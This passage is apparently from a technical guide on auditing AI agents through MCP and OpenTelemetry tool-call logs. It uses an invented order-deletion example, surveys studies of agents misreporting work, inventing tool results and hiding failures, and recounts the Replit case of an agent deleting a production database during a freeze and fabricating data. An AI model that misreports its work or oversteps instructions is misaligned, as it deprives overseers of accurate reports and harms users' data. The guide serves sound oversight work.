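   "arguments": {"status": "test", "before": "2026-04-01"},
   "_meta": {
     "traceparent":
       "00-7c1e5a90b3d24f6e8a1b2c3d4e5f6071-5d0c9e3b7a1f2468-01"}}}
```

The `traceparent` value has four parts. The first, `00`, is the format version. The second, the long string, is the trace ID. The third, the shorter string, is the ID of the span that made the call, here the `execute_tool` span above. The last, `01`, is a flag showing that the caller may have recorded the trace. When the server receives the request, it creates a span with the same trace ID and records the caller's span as its parent. Software that later collects both spans can nest the server's span under the caller's.

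Model Context Protocol also reserves the keys `tracestate`, for data specific to a tracing vendor, and `baggage`, for any other values an application passes along. Other `_meta` keys have a prefix to prevent clashes, but these two and `traceparent` don't, because the C# library and other software already used the plain names. If one library wrote `traceparent` and another looked for a prefixed version, the trace would break.

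Older software may well send trace context in fields that a server looking only for `traceparent` would ignore. For example, a demonstration client in a 2025 conference talk published by AI Engineer sent its trace context in four fields, including `traceId` and `spanId`.

The context is in the message rather than in an HTTP header, so the same method works for servers that communicate through standard input and output. Support is spreading through the common libraries. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) documents a Go package that passes the context through `_meta` and links the client's and server's records into one trace. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building agents, had to patch private parts of the 1.x Python library to read the context on the server, but the 2.x library passes it on without patches.

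A joined trace of the shop's task might look like this:

```text
invoke_agent shop-assistant
├─ chat (the model requests the deletion)
├─ execute_tool delete_orders              180 ms
│  └─ tools/call delete_orders (server)    140 ms
└─ chat (the model writes its report)
```

If two agents had called `delete_orders` in the same second, the client-side log and the server's log would each have two entries, possibly all with the JSON-RPC `id` 7. A reader with two separate logs would have to guess from the arguments and timing which entries belonged together. In the joined trace, the parent ID connects each server span to one call, and the `invoke_agent` span above it identifies the agent. The trace also shows that the call in this example spent 40 milliseconds outside the server's span, for example on the network or in a gateway.

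The joined trace is most useful when the client and server records conflict. If the connection drops before the response arrives, the client records an error and the agent may report that the deletion failed. A server span that ended normally is good evidence that the tool's code still ran to the end. In the client's log alone, that call would look the same as one that never reached the server.

A missing server span is weaker evidence. The request may never have arrived, but the server may also have lacked instrumentation or ignored the trace context, or sampling may have discarded its span. The client chooses the identifiers, so they show how it labeled the call but don't prove who made it.

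### The end of MCP's own logging

MCP also has a logging feature that lets servers send clients messages with a severity level, such as "warning", and lets clients set the minimum level they want. The July 2026 version of MCP deprecated this feature, so developers should stop building on it, though it may keep working for now. The suggested replacements are OpenTelemetry and, for servers on the same machine as the client, standard error (stderr), the output stream that programs use for diagnostic text.

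The server's developer decided what to write in each message and whether to write any, so this feature was never a log of tool calls. groundcover, a monitoring company, supports the change partly because the old messages had no natural link to a span. A message such as "deleted 212 rows" might have appeared with nothing connecting it to a particular call.

The change can leave gaps in a gateway's records. The old messages traveled over the MCP connection, so a gateway could copy them. Text on stderr goes to the program that started the server, and OpenTelemetry records go wherever the server's operator sends them. An investigator may therefore need access to a system that the gateway's owner does not control.

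### No attribute for the change itself

None of the eight attributes on `execute_tool` identifies an object that the call changed or holds a value from before or after the change. One of the four MCP attributes, `mcp.resource.uri`, is a partial exception. An MCP server can offer resources, which are files or other data with an address, and can notify a client that one of them has changed. The attribute then holds the address of the changed resource, but it doesn't identify the call that caused the change or give the old or new contents. An ordinary `delete_orders` call doesn't involve this notification.

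Any information about the orders has to come from the result. If `delete_orders` had returned only `{"ok": true}`, the second span above would have no count, even with every optional attribute turned on. The tool's developer could have it return the order numbers of all deleted orders, and the span could store the whole list. But the list would still be under `gen_ai.tool.call.result`, the same key that holds a weather tool's forecast, so software searching for deleted orders would need to know how this tool formats its responses.

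## What can the log confirm or refute in the agent's own report?

A reader can check an agent's report against a tool-call log by working out which call must exist if each statement is true, then looking for that call. This requires a log that includes arguments and responses, which OpenTelemetry's default tool span does not include.

### Checking one report

Suppose the shop's agent had made four calls. The example is still invented, and this log is a shortened version:

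```text
1  09:13:58  list_orders    {"status":"test"}
             -> {"count":340}
2  09:14:03  delete_orders  {"status":"test","before":"2026-04-01"}
             -> {"ok":true,"deleted":212}
3  09:14:09  export_orders  {"file":"backup.csv"}
             -> error: "Disk full"
4  09:14:31  export_orders  {"file":"backup.csv"}
             -> {"ok":true}
```

The agent then reports: "I backed up the orders and then removed 221 test orders from before April. This did not affect any customer orders. I kept the newer test orders because the developers still need them."

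The reader first splits the agent's report into claims that can each be true or false independently. The opening sentence contains four: the agent made a backup, it did so before the deletion, it removed 221 orders, and those orders were test orders from before April. The reader then finds the call that each claim implies and compares the call's arguments, response and place in the sequence with the claim.

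| Claim | What the log holds | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The agent made a backup | Call 4, an export that returned `ok` | The export ran and the tool reported success |
| The backup came before the deletion | Deletion at 09:14:03, successful export at 09:14:31 | False |
| The agent removed 221 orders | A response of 212 | Contradicts the response |
| They were test orders from before April | A filter for test orders and a cutoff of April 1 | Matches the request |
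| Customer orders are unaffected | No call that checked them | Unsettled |
| The agent kept newer orders for the developers' sake | Nothing about reasons | Unsettled |

The most serious error is the wrong sequence of events. A backup made 28 seconds after the deletion would not contain the deleted orders, so the employee could not use it to restore them.

Finally, the reader checks the log for calls that the report leaves out. Here the report omits the failed export. That is harmless because the agent's second attempt worked, but the omission would matter a lot if the agent had given up after the first.

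An investigator who searches only part of the log can easily accuse an agent wrongly. Some of the agents that Smyth and colleagues tested handed part of their work to subagents, and the harnesses stored the subagents' activity differently. The researchers had to collect those records before they could say that neither an agent nor its subagents had opened a file.

### Which claims a log can settle

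A log can show whether the agent called a tool, ran a test command, got an error or left a step out of its summary. To check a claim that "all tests pass", the reader has to find the last test run, read its output, and see whether the agent edited the code afterwards. If it did, the agent never tested the final version. When the agent says it did not call a tool, or reports a call that does not appear in the log, the reader can rely on the log only to the extent that it is complete.

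Broad claims are easier to refute from the log than to confirm. If no text from a file reached the model, its claim to have read that file is false. But an agent can open a file and skip most of it. In 17.8% of the runs where Smyth and colleagues' agents opened every file, they read less than half of the lines.

The log can't show whether a change took effect, because a success response is only what the tool returned. The claim "This did not affect any customer orders" is even harder to check, since it covers everything the deletion might have affected. The log also doesn't contain the agent's reason for a choice. The employee asked only for orders from before April, which is enough to explain the cutoff, but the calls would look the same if the model had also been thinking about the developers.

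### Letting software do the checking

*Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that automates part of this check. The program that runs the tools writes a signed receipt for each call. The receipt holds the tool's name, the time, hashes (short fingerprints) of the input and output, the number of results, and a few key facts such as an email's sender. The model doesn't have the signing key, so it can't forge a receipt for a call that never ran.

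The model labels each claim in its answer, for example as a direct tool result, an inference, or a statement that a search found nothing, and cites a receipt. The system then checks the claim against the receipt. For "Alice sent you 3 emails", the number must match the recorded count. "Alice seems worried" is an inference, so the system checks only that there were emails from Alice.

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 constructed responses in four languages, 1,200 of which contained a deliberate error. NabaOS caught 94.2% of references to calls that never happened, 91.3% of false claims that a search found nothing, 87.6% of wrong counts and 78.4% of invented sources. It raised false alarms on 4% of the clean responses. The paper gives an overall detection rate of 91%, which looks too high, because the six types of error were equally common and their detection rates average about 87%. Real errors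 may also be subtler than planted ones. Of the claims that NabaOS marked as fully verified, 1.3% were wrong, mostly because the tool had returned bad data.

Deciding which call a sentence in the agent's report refers to is harder than looking up the receipt for that call. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) presents a tool that links the conclusions in a coding agent's report to the calls, files and tests behind them. The tool copies the session's records unchanged, but uses a language model to match records to the claims they support. Kim and colleagues therefore treat the records as evidence and the links as an interpretation, which a reviewer can check by opening the records.

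Just giving a log to a language model and asking whether the agent succeeded works badly. Advani had five models judge customer-service runs and scored how well they separated false successes from real ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best score was 0.64. On lists of calls from the personal-app tasks, where the judges had to tell false successes from failures the agent admitted, the best was 0.54, because the judges took a long series of calls as a sign of success. These judges date from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do better. A small classifier trained on call sequences from the app tasks scored 0.95. False successes in those tasks tended to have many calls that read data and none that changed anything, so it helps to check whether the log contains a call that could have made the reported change.

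### How often reports contradict the calls

Studies of this problem count different things, so their rates aren't directly comparable. They also don't need to show that an agent meant to deceive. *MCAIR* (2026), for example, defines the fault as a mismatch between the final report and the recorded run.

In 52.8% of the incomplete file reviews that Smyth and colleagues ran, the agent explicitly claimed to have read everything, and in another 27.5% its report did not mention that the review was incomplete. The combined rate of these two outcomes ranged from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. Agents that falsely claimed a full review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Smyth and colleagues designed the tasks to make a thorough review demanding, and refined them mainly by testing Claude Opus,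 so ordinary work may well produce lower rates.

Some agents report a result without calling any tool. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, tested 13 mostly older models on simulated weather, calendar and medical tools, with 200 runs for most models and 50 for three. The share of runs with an invented result ranged from zero for GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-7B to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, with Gemini 2.0 Flash at 38.5%.

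The harness was responsible for many of the runs with no tool calls. In 462 of the 469 such runs by proprietary models, the model wrote a tool request and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer without running the request. Someone reading the conversation would see what looks like a call, but a log made at the tool boundary would have no entry because the request never reached a tool.

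People can miss this too. Three annotators judged 100 of Gurram's runs. They had a description of each task but not the correct tool results. Gurram's automatic check disagreed with the annotators' majority on 18 runs. The correct results supported the check in 16 of those and the annotators in none. In eight of the 18, the agent had called no tool but described a plausible result.

Checking the log is a much more reliable way to tell whether an agent used a tool than filtering the text of its answer. *AgentAM* (2026), a study of an agent for metal 3D printing, reports a test in which the model called no tool. In 80.4% of runs it wrote a fake tool call as text, and in 17.5% it also made up the tool's result. A filter blocked 82% of these answers. With a neutral prompt, the model stopped writing fake calls and the filter blocked only 12%. However, 90% of the answers to requests for the tool's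 output still gave predictions, verdicts or recommended settings. With either prompt, the log would have shown no call behind the answers. Models seem to invent things less often when tools are available. *LiveMCPBench* (2025) found invention in 9% of 814 tool calls by Claude Sonnet 4.

Other agents call a tool but hide that it failed. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on 200 tasks with an obstacle, such as a broken file reader. When the reader was broken, the agents did not disclose the problem in 62.5% of cases on average, ranging from 27.5% for GPT-4.1 to 97.5% for Kimi K2. When the task was to download a document that did not exist, the agents wrote a fake one in 45% of cases on average. An employee who checked only the folder would find the file, but a log of the agent's actions would show that the agent had written it. In this case,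 the log is better evidence than the system state.

Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, got a very different result for plain errors. They asked Gemini 2.5 Flash for values it could get only from a tool, such as an account balance, and had the tool return nothing usable. The model misled the user in 14.1% of 688 cases with a typical company prompt, either by stating a value it didn't have or by giving a false reason for not answering. It never did this when the response had an error status, but did so in 45.3% of cases where the status was "ok" and the value was redacted.

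The two studies used different models and tasks, which may explain the disagreement. Many of Guo and colleagues' tasks also required a fixed format, such as a multiple-choice answer, and removing that requirement lowered the rate of undisclosed failures by 22.5 to 40 percentage points in three models.

Sethi and colleagues' result is a strong reason to store full responses, because the agent was most likely to mislead the user in cases that a status-only log would record as successes. When the prompt required the model to state, before answering, whether retrieval had worked, the rate fell from 14.1% to 0.87%.

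Agents' reports also become less accurate when another system is assigned part of the work. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar* (2026), researchers removed a tool that the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. False reports of completion rose from 6.2% to 64.4% across nine deployments. The agent's log would show no call for that step, but a reader would also need the other system's log to know that the step had not been done.

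*How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, for example by announcing that a deployment had succeeded when it had failed. This figure leaves out false reports that nobody noticed. Between February 2025 and April 2026, episodes of all kinds became rarer, but the share involving misreporting grew.

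Many of the false reports that developers catch would pass a check against the log. For example, if an agent edits the code for a button and wrongly says the button now works, the log contains the edit, but someone has to press the button to discover that it doesn't work.

### The Replit database

In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit, a platform whose AI agent writes and runs code. SFist (2025) reports that the agent deleted Lemkin's production database during a code freeze, despite instructions to change nothing, and fabricated reports and user data.

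The agent also gave Lemkin false information about recovery. In posts quoted by a press report in the AI Incident Database, Lemkin wrote that the agent had said a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed all versions of the database. The rollback then worked. The Stack notes that Replit's documentation described a rollback feature that covered database changes. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin thought the agent had either made up its answer or not known about the recovery options.

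A complete call log would have been most useful for checking the agent's claim that it had destroyed every version. If none of the logged commands touched a backup or checkpoint, Lemkin would immediately have had good reason to doubt the claim. The log would also have shown whether the agent tried a rollback or looked up the documentation before it called a rollback impossible. If it had done neither, the log would have contained no basis for its answer. But the log could not have shown that a rollback would work, so someone would still have had to read the documentation or try one.

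The log would also have helped identify the fabricated user data. If the agent added the records through a tool, they would appear in the arguments of its calls, showing that they came from the model rather than from people signing up.

The agent's later confession also needs checking. Tom's Hardware quotes it as admitting that it "panicked" and "ran database commands without permission". The log would show which commands ran and when, and the conversation would show that Lemkin had ordered a freeze, but neither record could establish that the agent panicked.

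### False statements inside a call

An agent's report can match the log even when the logged tool calls contain false claims, because the model writes the arguments. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes agents that sent emails with invented testimonials and user numbers. In one email, a Claude Opus model wrote that "many teachers are already using it". If that agent reported "I sent the emails", a log of the mail tool would support the report with the address and full text of every message, but nothing in the log would mark the invented claims as false.

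The same problem arises wherever a tool accepts free text, such as a commit message or a note on a support case. Suppose `delete_orders` required a `reason` argument, and the agent wrote "Employee confirmed that these are test orders" when the employee had confirmed nothing. Someone reading the log later could easily mistake that sentence for a record of approval.

It is safer to treat text like this as another self-report and check it the same way. For the emails, the reader would look for an earlier call that fetched user numbers. For the deletion, they would look for the employee's answer, which would be in the gateway's record of a retried call if the server had asked for confirmation.

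## Why does a logged call not show what the tool changed?

When the shop's agent called `delete_orders`, the log recorded a filter and the response `{"ok":true,"deleted":212}`. It did not record which orders were in the database, how the tool's code worked, or what other programs were doing at the time, all of which also affected what the call did to the shop's data.

### The argument

A call has two results, a new state and a response, and both depend on the same four things:

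```text
new state = F(old state, arguments, code, other activity)
response  = G(old state, arguments, code, other activity)
```

The old state is everything in the system just before the call. The code includes the tool's settings and any rules in the database behind it. Other activity is what other people and programs do to the same system while the call runs. F stands for what happens, and G for what the tool's developer chose to send back.

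A log entry contains only the arguments and the response. Many combinations of old state, code and other activity give the same response to the same arguments, and they can lead to different new states. For example, these two shops would have identical log entries for the deletion:

| | Shop A | Shop B |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from before April with the status `test` | 212, all created by developers | 212, nine of them placed by customers |
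| Response | `{"ok":true,"deleted":212}` | `{"ok":true,"deleted":212}` |
| After the call | Every customer's order is still there | Nine customers' orders are gone |

Even knowing the state after a call would not be enough to establish what the call changed. If an agent sets a price to $20 and the call succeeds, the log is decent evidence that the price was then $20. But the price may already have been $20, in which case the call changed nothing.

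A reader could work out the full change from a log entry if all of these were true:

1. The reader knows the old state of everything the call could touch.
2. The reader has the exact code that ran, with its settings and the database's rules, and that code always does the same thing with the same inputs.
3. The log contains every input. Tools often use inputs that aren't arguments, such as the current time or the caller's permissions.
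4. The tool ran exactly once, and all the work it started has finished.
5. Nothing else changed the same data during the call, or the reader knows what did and when.

When an agent works alone in a sandbox, its log can come close to showing what the tools changed. If the sandbox starts from a saved disk image and every change goes through a logged call, someone can load the image and replay the calls. This doesn't work for a shop's live database, because customers place orders all day, so the agent isn't working alone and some changes don't go through logged calls.

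A more detailed tool response can supply some of the missing information. If `delete_orders` returned a copy of every order it deleted, the reader would not need another source to learn what those orders contained. But the reader would have to trust the tool to list them correctly, and the list would cover only the changes its developer thought to include.

### What happened to the orders

The shop in the example was Shop B, whose checkout page gave the status `test` to any order that used a discount code meant for developers. Nine customers had found the code, and the agent's call deleted their orders along with 203 actual test orders. So the agent's report that no customer orders were affected was false.

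Deleting the 212 orders from the orders table also triggered a database rule that deleted their 640 shipment records. The shop's search index, a separate copy of the order data that makes searches faster, contained the deleted orders for another ten minutes.

| Change | Does any logged field show it? |
|---|---|
| 212 orders deleted | Yes, as a count in the response, but without order numbers |
| Nine of them were customers' orders | No. The filter's `"status":"test"` suggests the opposite |
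| 640 shipment records deleted | No |
| Search index out of date for ten minutes | No |

The log doesn't show most of what the tool changed because the developer wrote `delete_orders` to return only a count of orders. The count was accurate, the gateway copied it correctly, and nobody tampered with the log or lost part of it.

### Filters that depend on current data

The arguments `{"status":"test","before":"2026-04-01"}` are a selector, a condition that the database checks against each order when the command runs, so they don't identify any particular order. An investigator who reads the log in October can run the same selector again, but it will only match orders that meet the condition in October. The 212 orders are gone, and someone may have corrected the labels on others.

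If the call had listed order numbers, the log would at least show which orders the agent had asked the tool to delete. But many common arguments are selectors, such as "the latest invoice", a customer's name, or a code branch called `main`.

The handles that replaced sessions in MCP have the same weakness. Two `checkout` calls with the handle `bsk_a1b2c3` look the same in a log even if someone emptied the basket and refilled it between the calls.

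### Defaults and rewriting inside the tool

A tool's code can add to or change the arguments before acting on them. For example, `delete_orders` has to convert the date `2026-04-01` to an exact time, and midnight in London is eight hours before midnight in Los Angeles. An order from late on March 31 could fall on either side of the cutoff, depending on which time zone the code uses. The log would contain the same date either way.

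The code might also have a default limit, such as 1,000 orders per call, so a request to delete every matching order might delete only some of them. Or it might just mark the orders as deleted and hide them, as many applications do, which makes recovery easy but leaves customers' personal data in the database. A tool that hides records and a tool that erases them could both return `"deleted": 212`.

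*Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives real examples of tools whose code does more than their descriptions state. One tool is described as saving generated server code to a file, but it also changes the file's permissions to make it executable. A log of the call would contain the filename and the response, which would give a reader no reason to suspect the permission change.

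### Cascades, triggers and copies

Some changes happen outside the tool's code altogether. The shop's database has a rule like this one:

```sql
CREATE TABLE shipments (
  id        bigint PRIMARY KEY,
  order_id  bigint REFERENCES orders(id) ON DELETE CASCADE
);
```

`ON DELETE CASCADE` makes the database delete a shipment record whenever someone deletes the order it belongs to. This rule is often sensible, because a shipment record without an order is usually clutter. The tool sent one command to delete orders, and the database applied the rule itself. A database normally returns a count of only the rows deleted from the table named in the command, so the tool's code received 212, not 852.

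If the rule had been `ON DELETE SET NULL`, the database would have kept all 640 shipment records and cleared their order numbers. The request, the tool's code and the response would all have been the same. Someone investigating the deletion would need the database's table definitions as they stood that day to know whether the shipment records were deleted or kept.

A trigger is a more general version of the same thing. It is code that the database runs when a row changes, and it can do almost anything the database allows, such as returning the products in a deleted order to stock. A trigger can also start other triggers, so a tool's developer may not know everything a single command sets off.

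The search index went out of date for a different reason. A scheduled job periodically copied changes into it, and the job next ran ten minutes after the deletion. An employee who searched for a deleted order at 09:20 would have found it and could reasonably have concluded that the deletion had failed. The tool had already returned its response by then, so the response could not have included this search result.

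### Partial failure

A tool that does several things can fail after doing some of them. To prevent this, a database can group changes into a transaction and either keep them all or undo them all. But a transaction normally covers only one database. If a tool deletes orders and then calls a separate accounting service to update its totals, undoing the deletion won't reverse an update the service has already made.

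In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), `isError` doesn't show how far the tool got, because it covers both rejected arguments and failed calls to outside services.

The specification recommends passing these errors to the model so that it can correct its request and try again. This is useful for the agent, but it can produce a misleading log. Suppose the tool had deleted 150 of the 212 orders before losing its connection, and the agent had then repeated the call:

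```text
09:14:03  delete_orders  -> error: "Connection lost"
09:14:20  delete_orders  -> {"ok":true,"deleted":62}
```

The successful calls add up to 62 deleted orders. The other 150 disappeared during a call logged as failed.

### Work that hasn't finished

A tool can also return a success before it has changed anything. It might queue a job, get confirmation that the job is in the queue, and return `{"ok": true}`. HTTP has a status code for this, 202 Accepted. *2××* reproduces the HTTP specification's definition, which describes the response as "intentionally noncommittal" because the server may never act on the request. HTTP also has no way to send a second status code when the work finishes. If the tool treats a 202 as a success, the log will show a success for a job that may fail an hour later.

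MCP has an official extension for slow work, called Tasks. Under Model Context Protocol's *2663 tasks extension*, a server can answer a tool call with a task handle instead of a result. The handle contains an identifier and a status, usually `working`. The client then asks for the status by sending `tasks/get` with the identifier until the task ends. A slow version of the shop's deletion might leave these entries in a log:

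```text
09:14:03  tools/call delete_orders
          -> resultType "task", taskId "task-51", status "working"
09:14:04  tasks/get task-51
          -> resultType "complete", status "working"
09:14:09  tasks/get task-51
          -> resultType "complete", status "completed",
             isError true, "Connection lost"
```

These fields are easy to misread. At 09:14:04, `complete` means that the server has fully answered the status request, although the deletion is still running. At 09:14:09, `completed` means that the tool returned a result, in this case an error. The extension reserves the status `failed` for JSON-RPC errors, so a chart that counts only `failed` tasks would omit this one.

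The final result may also be hard to find. A client polling over HTTP must put the task's identifier in the `Mcp-Name` header, where an ordinary call has the tool's name. A search of that header for `delete_orders` would find the first entry above but not the two later ones. The server can also push the final result to the client as a notification, so a log that records only requests and their direct responses might not include it.

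If the client crashes and never checks the task again, the log may contain only `working`. The result may not stay available, because any task can have a time limit, after which the server may mark it as failed and delete it. A sample handle in *Tasks Tutorial* has a five-minute limit. A `failed` status can therefore result from an expired time limit, so it doesn't prove that the work never happened.

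Cancelling a task leaves a similar gap. The server must acknowledge a cancellation but doesn't have to stop the work. The client is allowed to stop tracking the task as soon as it sends the cancellation request, without checking how the task ended. A log could therefore end with an acknowledged cancellation even though the server went on to delete every order.

Tasks still gives an investigator more information than `{"ok": true}` from a tool that has queued a job without reporting it. The handle shows that the work was unfinished, and the identifier connects the call to its later result. Model Context Protocol also suggests reporting progress on batch jobs in status messages, which could show how many orders the tool had handled before it failed. But both the client and the server have to support the extension, and support varies between clients.

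### Lost responses and retries

Sometimes the tool finishes its work but the response never arrives. The server can't use the original request to tell the client what happened, because Model Context Protocol forbids any further messages about a request once its response stream has closed.

Suppose this had happened to the shop's deletion, and the client had sent the call again:

```text
09:14:03  delete_orders  id 7  -> no response
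09:14:35  delete_orders  id 8  -> {"ok":true,"deleted":0}
```

Request 7 may have deleted all 212 orders, leaving none for request 8 to delete. Or request 7 may never have reached the server, and someone else may have already removed the test orders. Both explanations fit the log, and the agent would have no better basis than an investigator for choosing between them.

Whether a retry does harm depends on whether the operation is idempotent, meaning that repeating it has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a price to $20 is idempotent, but refunding $20 is not. *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026), a security guide from the US National Security Agency, warns that MCP does not directly enforce idempotency and that developers may overlook it entirely.

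Retries can also happen where the gateway doesn't record them. The tool may send a request to a payment company using software that automatically tries again if the connection fails. In an internet draft on HTTP retries, Nottingham argues that no web application can count on a request not being repeated, even when repeating it is unsafe. One logged refund call could lead to two requests to the payment company, while the log shows a single success. Services can guard against this by recognizing repeated requests, but a reader can't tell from the tool call whether the payment company does.

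### Changes by other people and programs

Other people and programs can change the data between an agent's calls. The shop's agent listed the test orders at 09:13:58, got a count of 340, and deleted orders at 09:14:03. In those five seconds, an employee could have relabeled an order, or the checkout page could have given a new order the `test` status. Even if the agent had inspected every order it listed, it could still have deleted one it hadn't seen.

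Comparing the database before and after the call has the same problem. If there were 340 test orders and the agent deleted 212, 128 should remain. But if developers created three more that morning, a check at noon would find 131, and the agent would appear to have deleted only 209.

Two changes can also combine to produce a result that neither would have caused alone. Suppose `delete_orders` first collects the numbers of the matching orders and then deletes them in a separate command. Just after the tool collects the number of an order mislabeled as a test, an employee corrects the order's status. The tool still deletes the order. Whether this can happen depends on how the tool uses transactions and locks, which prevent other programs from changing data in use. The log entry doesn't include the tool's transactions or locks.

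### When the description doesn't match the code

Someone reading a log has to decide what a name like `delete_orders` means. Most readers will not have the server's code, so they will rely on the tool's description, which is also what the model had when it chose the tool.

Shi and colleagues checked how often such descriptions match the code. They extracted 19,200 tools from 2,214 public MCP servers written in Python. Of these, 2,170 had no description, which left 17,030 to check. Without running the tools, their program, DCIChecker, collected each tool's main function, the project functions it called (up to three levels deep), and any sensitive operations such as network requests.

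The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4.5 compare each description with the code twice, asking once whether the two were consistent and once whether they were inconsistent. If the answers differed, the researchers used a third prompt to decide between them. On 400 tools that people had also checked, they found 47% of the real mismatches with the consistency prompt alone and 97% with the full method.

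DCIChecker found mismatches in 1,907 tools, or 11.2% of those it checked, and 35% of the servers had at least one. In a manual check, people overturned 8 of 200 reported mismatches and found mismatches in 5 of 200 tools that DCIChecker had passed. Because DCIChecker passed far more tools than it flagged, those error rates would raise the estimated share to roughly 13%, though that estimate relies on only five missed cases.

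Most of these tools don't make undisclosed changes. The most common mismatch, at 35.4% of cases, was a description that listed more than the code did. Undeclared side effects made up 24.8%, or about 470 tools, just under 3% of those checked. These include tools that changed stored data, used far more computing resources than their descriptions indicated, or sent data elsewhere. The study counts undeclared functions separately, such as a local file search that also searches cloud storage, so the share of tools that do more than their descriptions state must be somewhat higher than 3%.

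The real cases show why this matters for a log:

| Description | What the code does | What a log of the call would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Converts a local PDF file to Markdown | Uploads the PDF to an outside service | A local conversion |
| Submits an order to an exchange after the user approves it | Submits the order without asking | An approved trade |
| Sends a document for processing and returns its text | Also saves intermediate files to disk | A request for text |

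A small share of the servers, 8.3%, accounted for 60.3% of the mismatches. The study covers only Python. *From Docs to Descriptions* (2026), which gathered more than 10,000 servers from public sources, counted 3,221 in Python and 4,464 in TypeScript or a mix of TypeScript and JavaScript. A company's own servers might have more or fewer mismatches than public ones.

A description that matched the tool's code wouldn't have helped the shop much. If `delete_orders` were described as deleting orders that match a filter, DCIChecker would probably pass the description, because the code does that. The rule that deleted 640 shipment records is in the database, not in the tool's code.

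Tools also change without changing their names. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026), a census of 21,643 MCP servers, found that half of the servers with more than one version had changed what they advertised, two in five silently. Another 370 had moved to a different host under the same name. The registry that lists these servers doesn't keep versions of the tool definitions, so an investigator who looks up `delete_orders` today may read a description that did not exist when the agent made its call.

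The July 2026 version of MCP recommends that servers identify themselves in every response, and a gateway can record that identity. But each server supplies its own identity, and Model Context Protocol warns that two servers can use the same name. It is safer for the gateway operator to save a copy of each tool's definition whenever it changes, and safer still for the server operator to record which version of the code was running.

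### Tool annotations

MCP also lets a server describe a tool's behavior in a form that software can use. These annotations are part of the tool's definition. There are four true-or-false hints, along with an optional display title:

| Hint | Meaning when true | Default | Reasonable value for `delete_orders` |
|---|---|---|---|
| `readOnlyHint` | The tool doesn't modify its environment | false | false |
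| `destructiveHint` | The tool may destroy things, not just add them | true | true |
| `idempotentHint` | Repeating the call with the same arguments is safe | false | true |
| `openWorldHint` | The tool deals with outside people or systems | true | false |

By default, a client should treat a tool with no annotations as one that can change things, destroy data, do further damage if called again, and reach outside systems. docs.rs' *Struct ToolAnnotations*, part of a Rust library's documentation, adds that `destructiveHint` is meaningful only if `readOnlyHint` is false.

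The specification requires clients to treat annotations as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server, because the server writes them and nothing in the protocol checks them against the code. A malicious server could mark a tool that deletes files as read-only. An honest developer could add a write to a read-only tool and forget to update the annotation. Model Context Protocol's *Record Class McpSchema.ToolAnnotations*, which documents the Java version, says clients should never decide how to use a tool based on annotations from an untrusted server.

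During the original review of tool annotations, Justin Spahr-Summers, one of MCP's creators, asked how a client could use a flag that could not be trusted. Basil Hosmer, another participant, argued that clients should ignore annotations from untrusted servers entirely. Under the compromise in the specification, every annotation is only a hint, and each client decides how much weight to give it.

A Model Context Protocol post about the hints argues that they are still useful. A company that runs its own servers has good reason to trust their annotations, so its clients can skip the confirmation prompt for a read-only tool and show a warning before a destructive one. A program that enforces company rules can combine the hints with other evidence, so not every hint has to be true. The post also acknowledges that many servers have no annotations and that clients differ in how strictly they apply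 the defaults. It recommends that developers rely on other measures for safety guarantees, such as network controls or a sandbox.

This is a reasonable case for using hints to decide when to ask a person for approval. Hints are less useful as evidence after a call. If a gateway saves the annotations, an investigator can start with the tools not marked as read-only, which may remove most of a long log from the first search. But a false `readOnlyHint` would remove the call the investigator needs, so this approach makes sense only for servers whose code someone has checked.

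Even accurate annotations describe a tool in general, not a particular call. `delete_orders` would have the same four values whether a call deleted 212 orders or none, and whether or not nine of the deleted orders belonged to customers. `idempotentHint` isn't quite right for this tool, because if the checkout page mislabeled another old order between two identical calls, the second call would delete that order too.

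The maintainers have set up a group to consider changes. Its draft proposals include preflight checks, which would run before a call. For a tool like `delete_orders`, such a check might warn the employee about what the filter matched. The group is also discussing annotations on tool responses, which could describe what one call did instead of what the tool might do. A server could then mark a response as destructive because it had deleted something, though the reader would still be relying on the server's own account.

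## What can be missing from the log or wrong in it?

The shop's log had an accurate entry for every call the agent made, but it still didn't show which orders the agent deleted. Real logs are often less complete. Some actions never pass through the gateway, and some entries are lost or wrong by the time an investigator reads them.

### Actions outside the gateway

A gateway can log only the messages it forwards. If the shop's order database also accepts commands from a script on the agent's machine, the gateway's log will have no entry for what that script does to the orders.

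Tools that run shell commands or code cause large gaps, because one call can do almost anything:

```text
09:20:11  run_command  {"command": "python cleanup.py"}
          -> {"exit_code": 0, "output": "done"}
```

If the log records only that the agent ran `cleanup.py`, the reader can't tell whether the script deleted ten thousand files or just printed a word. If the agent wrote the script through an earlier logged call, the reader can find the code in that call's arguments. But the code might load other code or act on whatever files it found when it ran, so reading it may not show what the script did.

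Some agents write short programs that call tools. FastMCP, a Python toolkit for building MCP servers and clients, has a "code mode" for this. FastMCP's *Changelog* (2026) lists a June release that caps the number of tool calls in one execution, so one execution can contain several. If the program runs inside the server, a gateway in front of that server receives a single request to run code, and only logging inside the server can record the separate calls.

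A network gateway also has no record of calls made through local servers. AuthZed's *Auditing and Logging MCP Server Activity for Compliance* describes a developer's agent that reads a production database through a server on the developer's machine. The gateway doesn't record that call, though the database's log might include the query.

Model providers run some tools on their own machines, as Anthropic does with web search. Those requests don't pass through the customer's gateway, so its log misses them. The harness may receive an account of the search in the model's response, but the provider would hold any fuller record.

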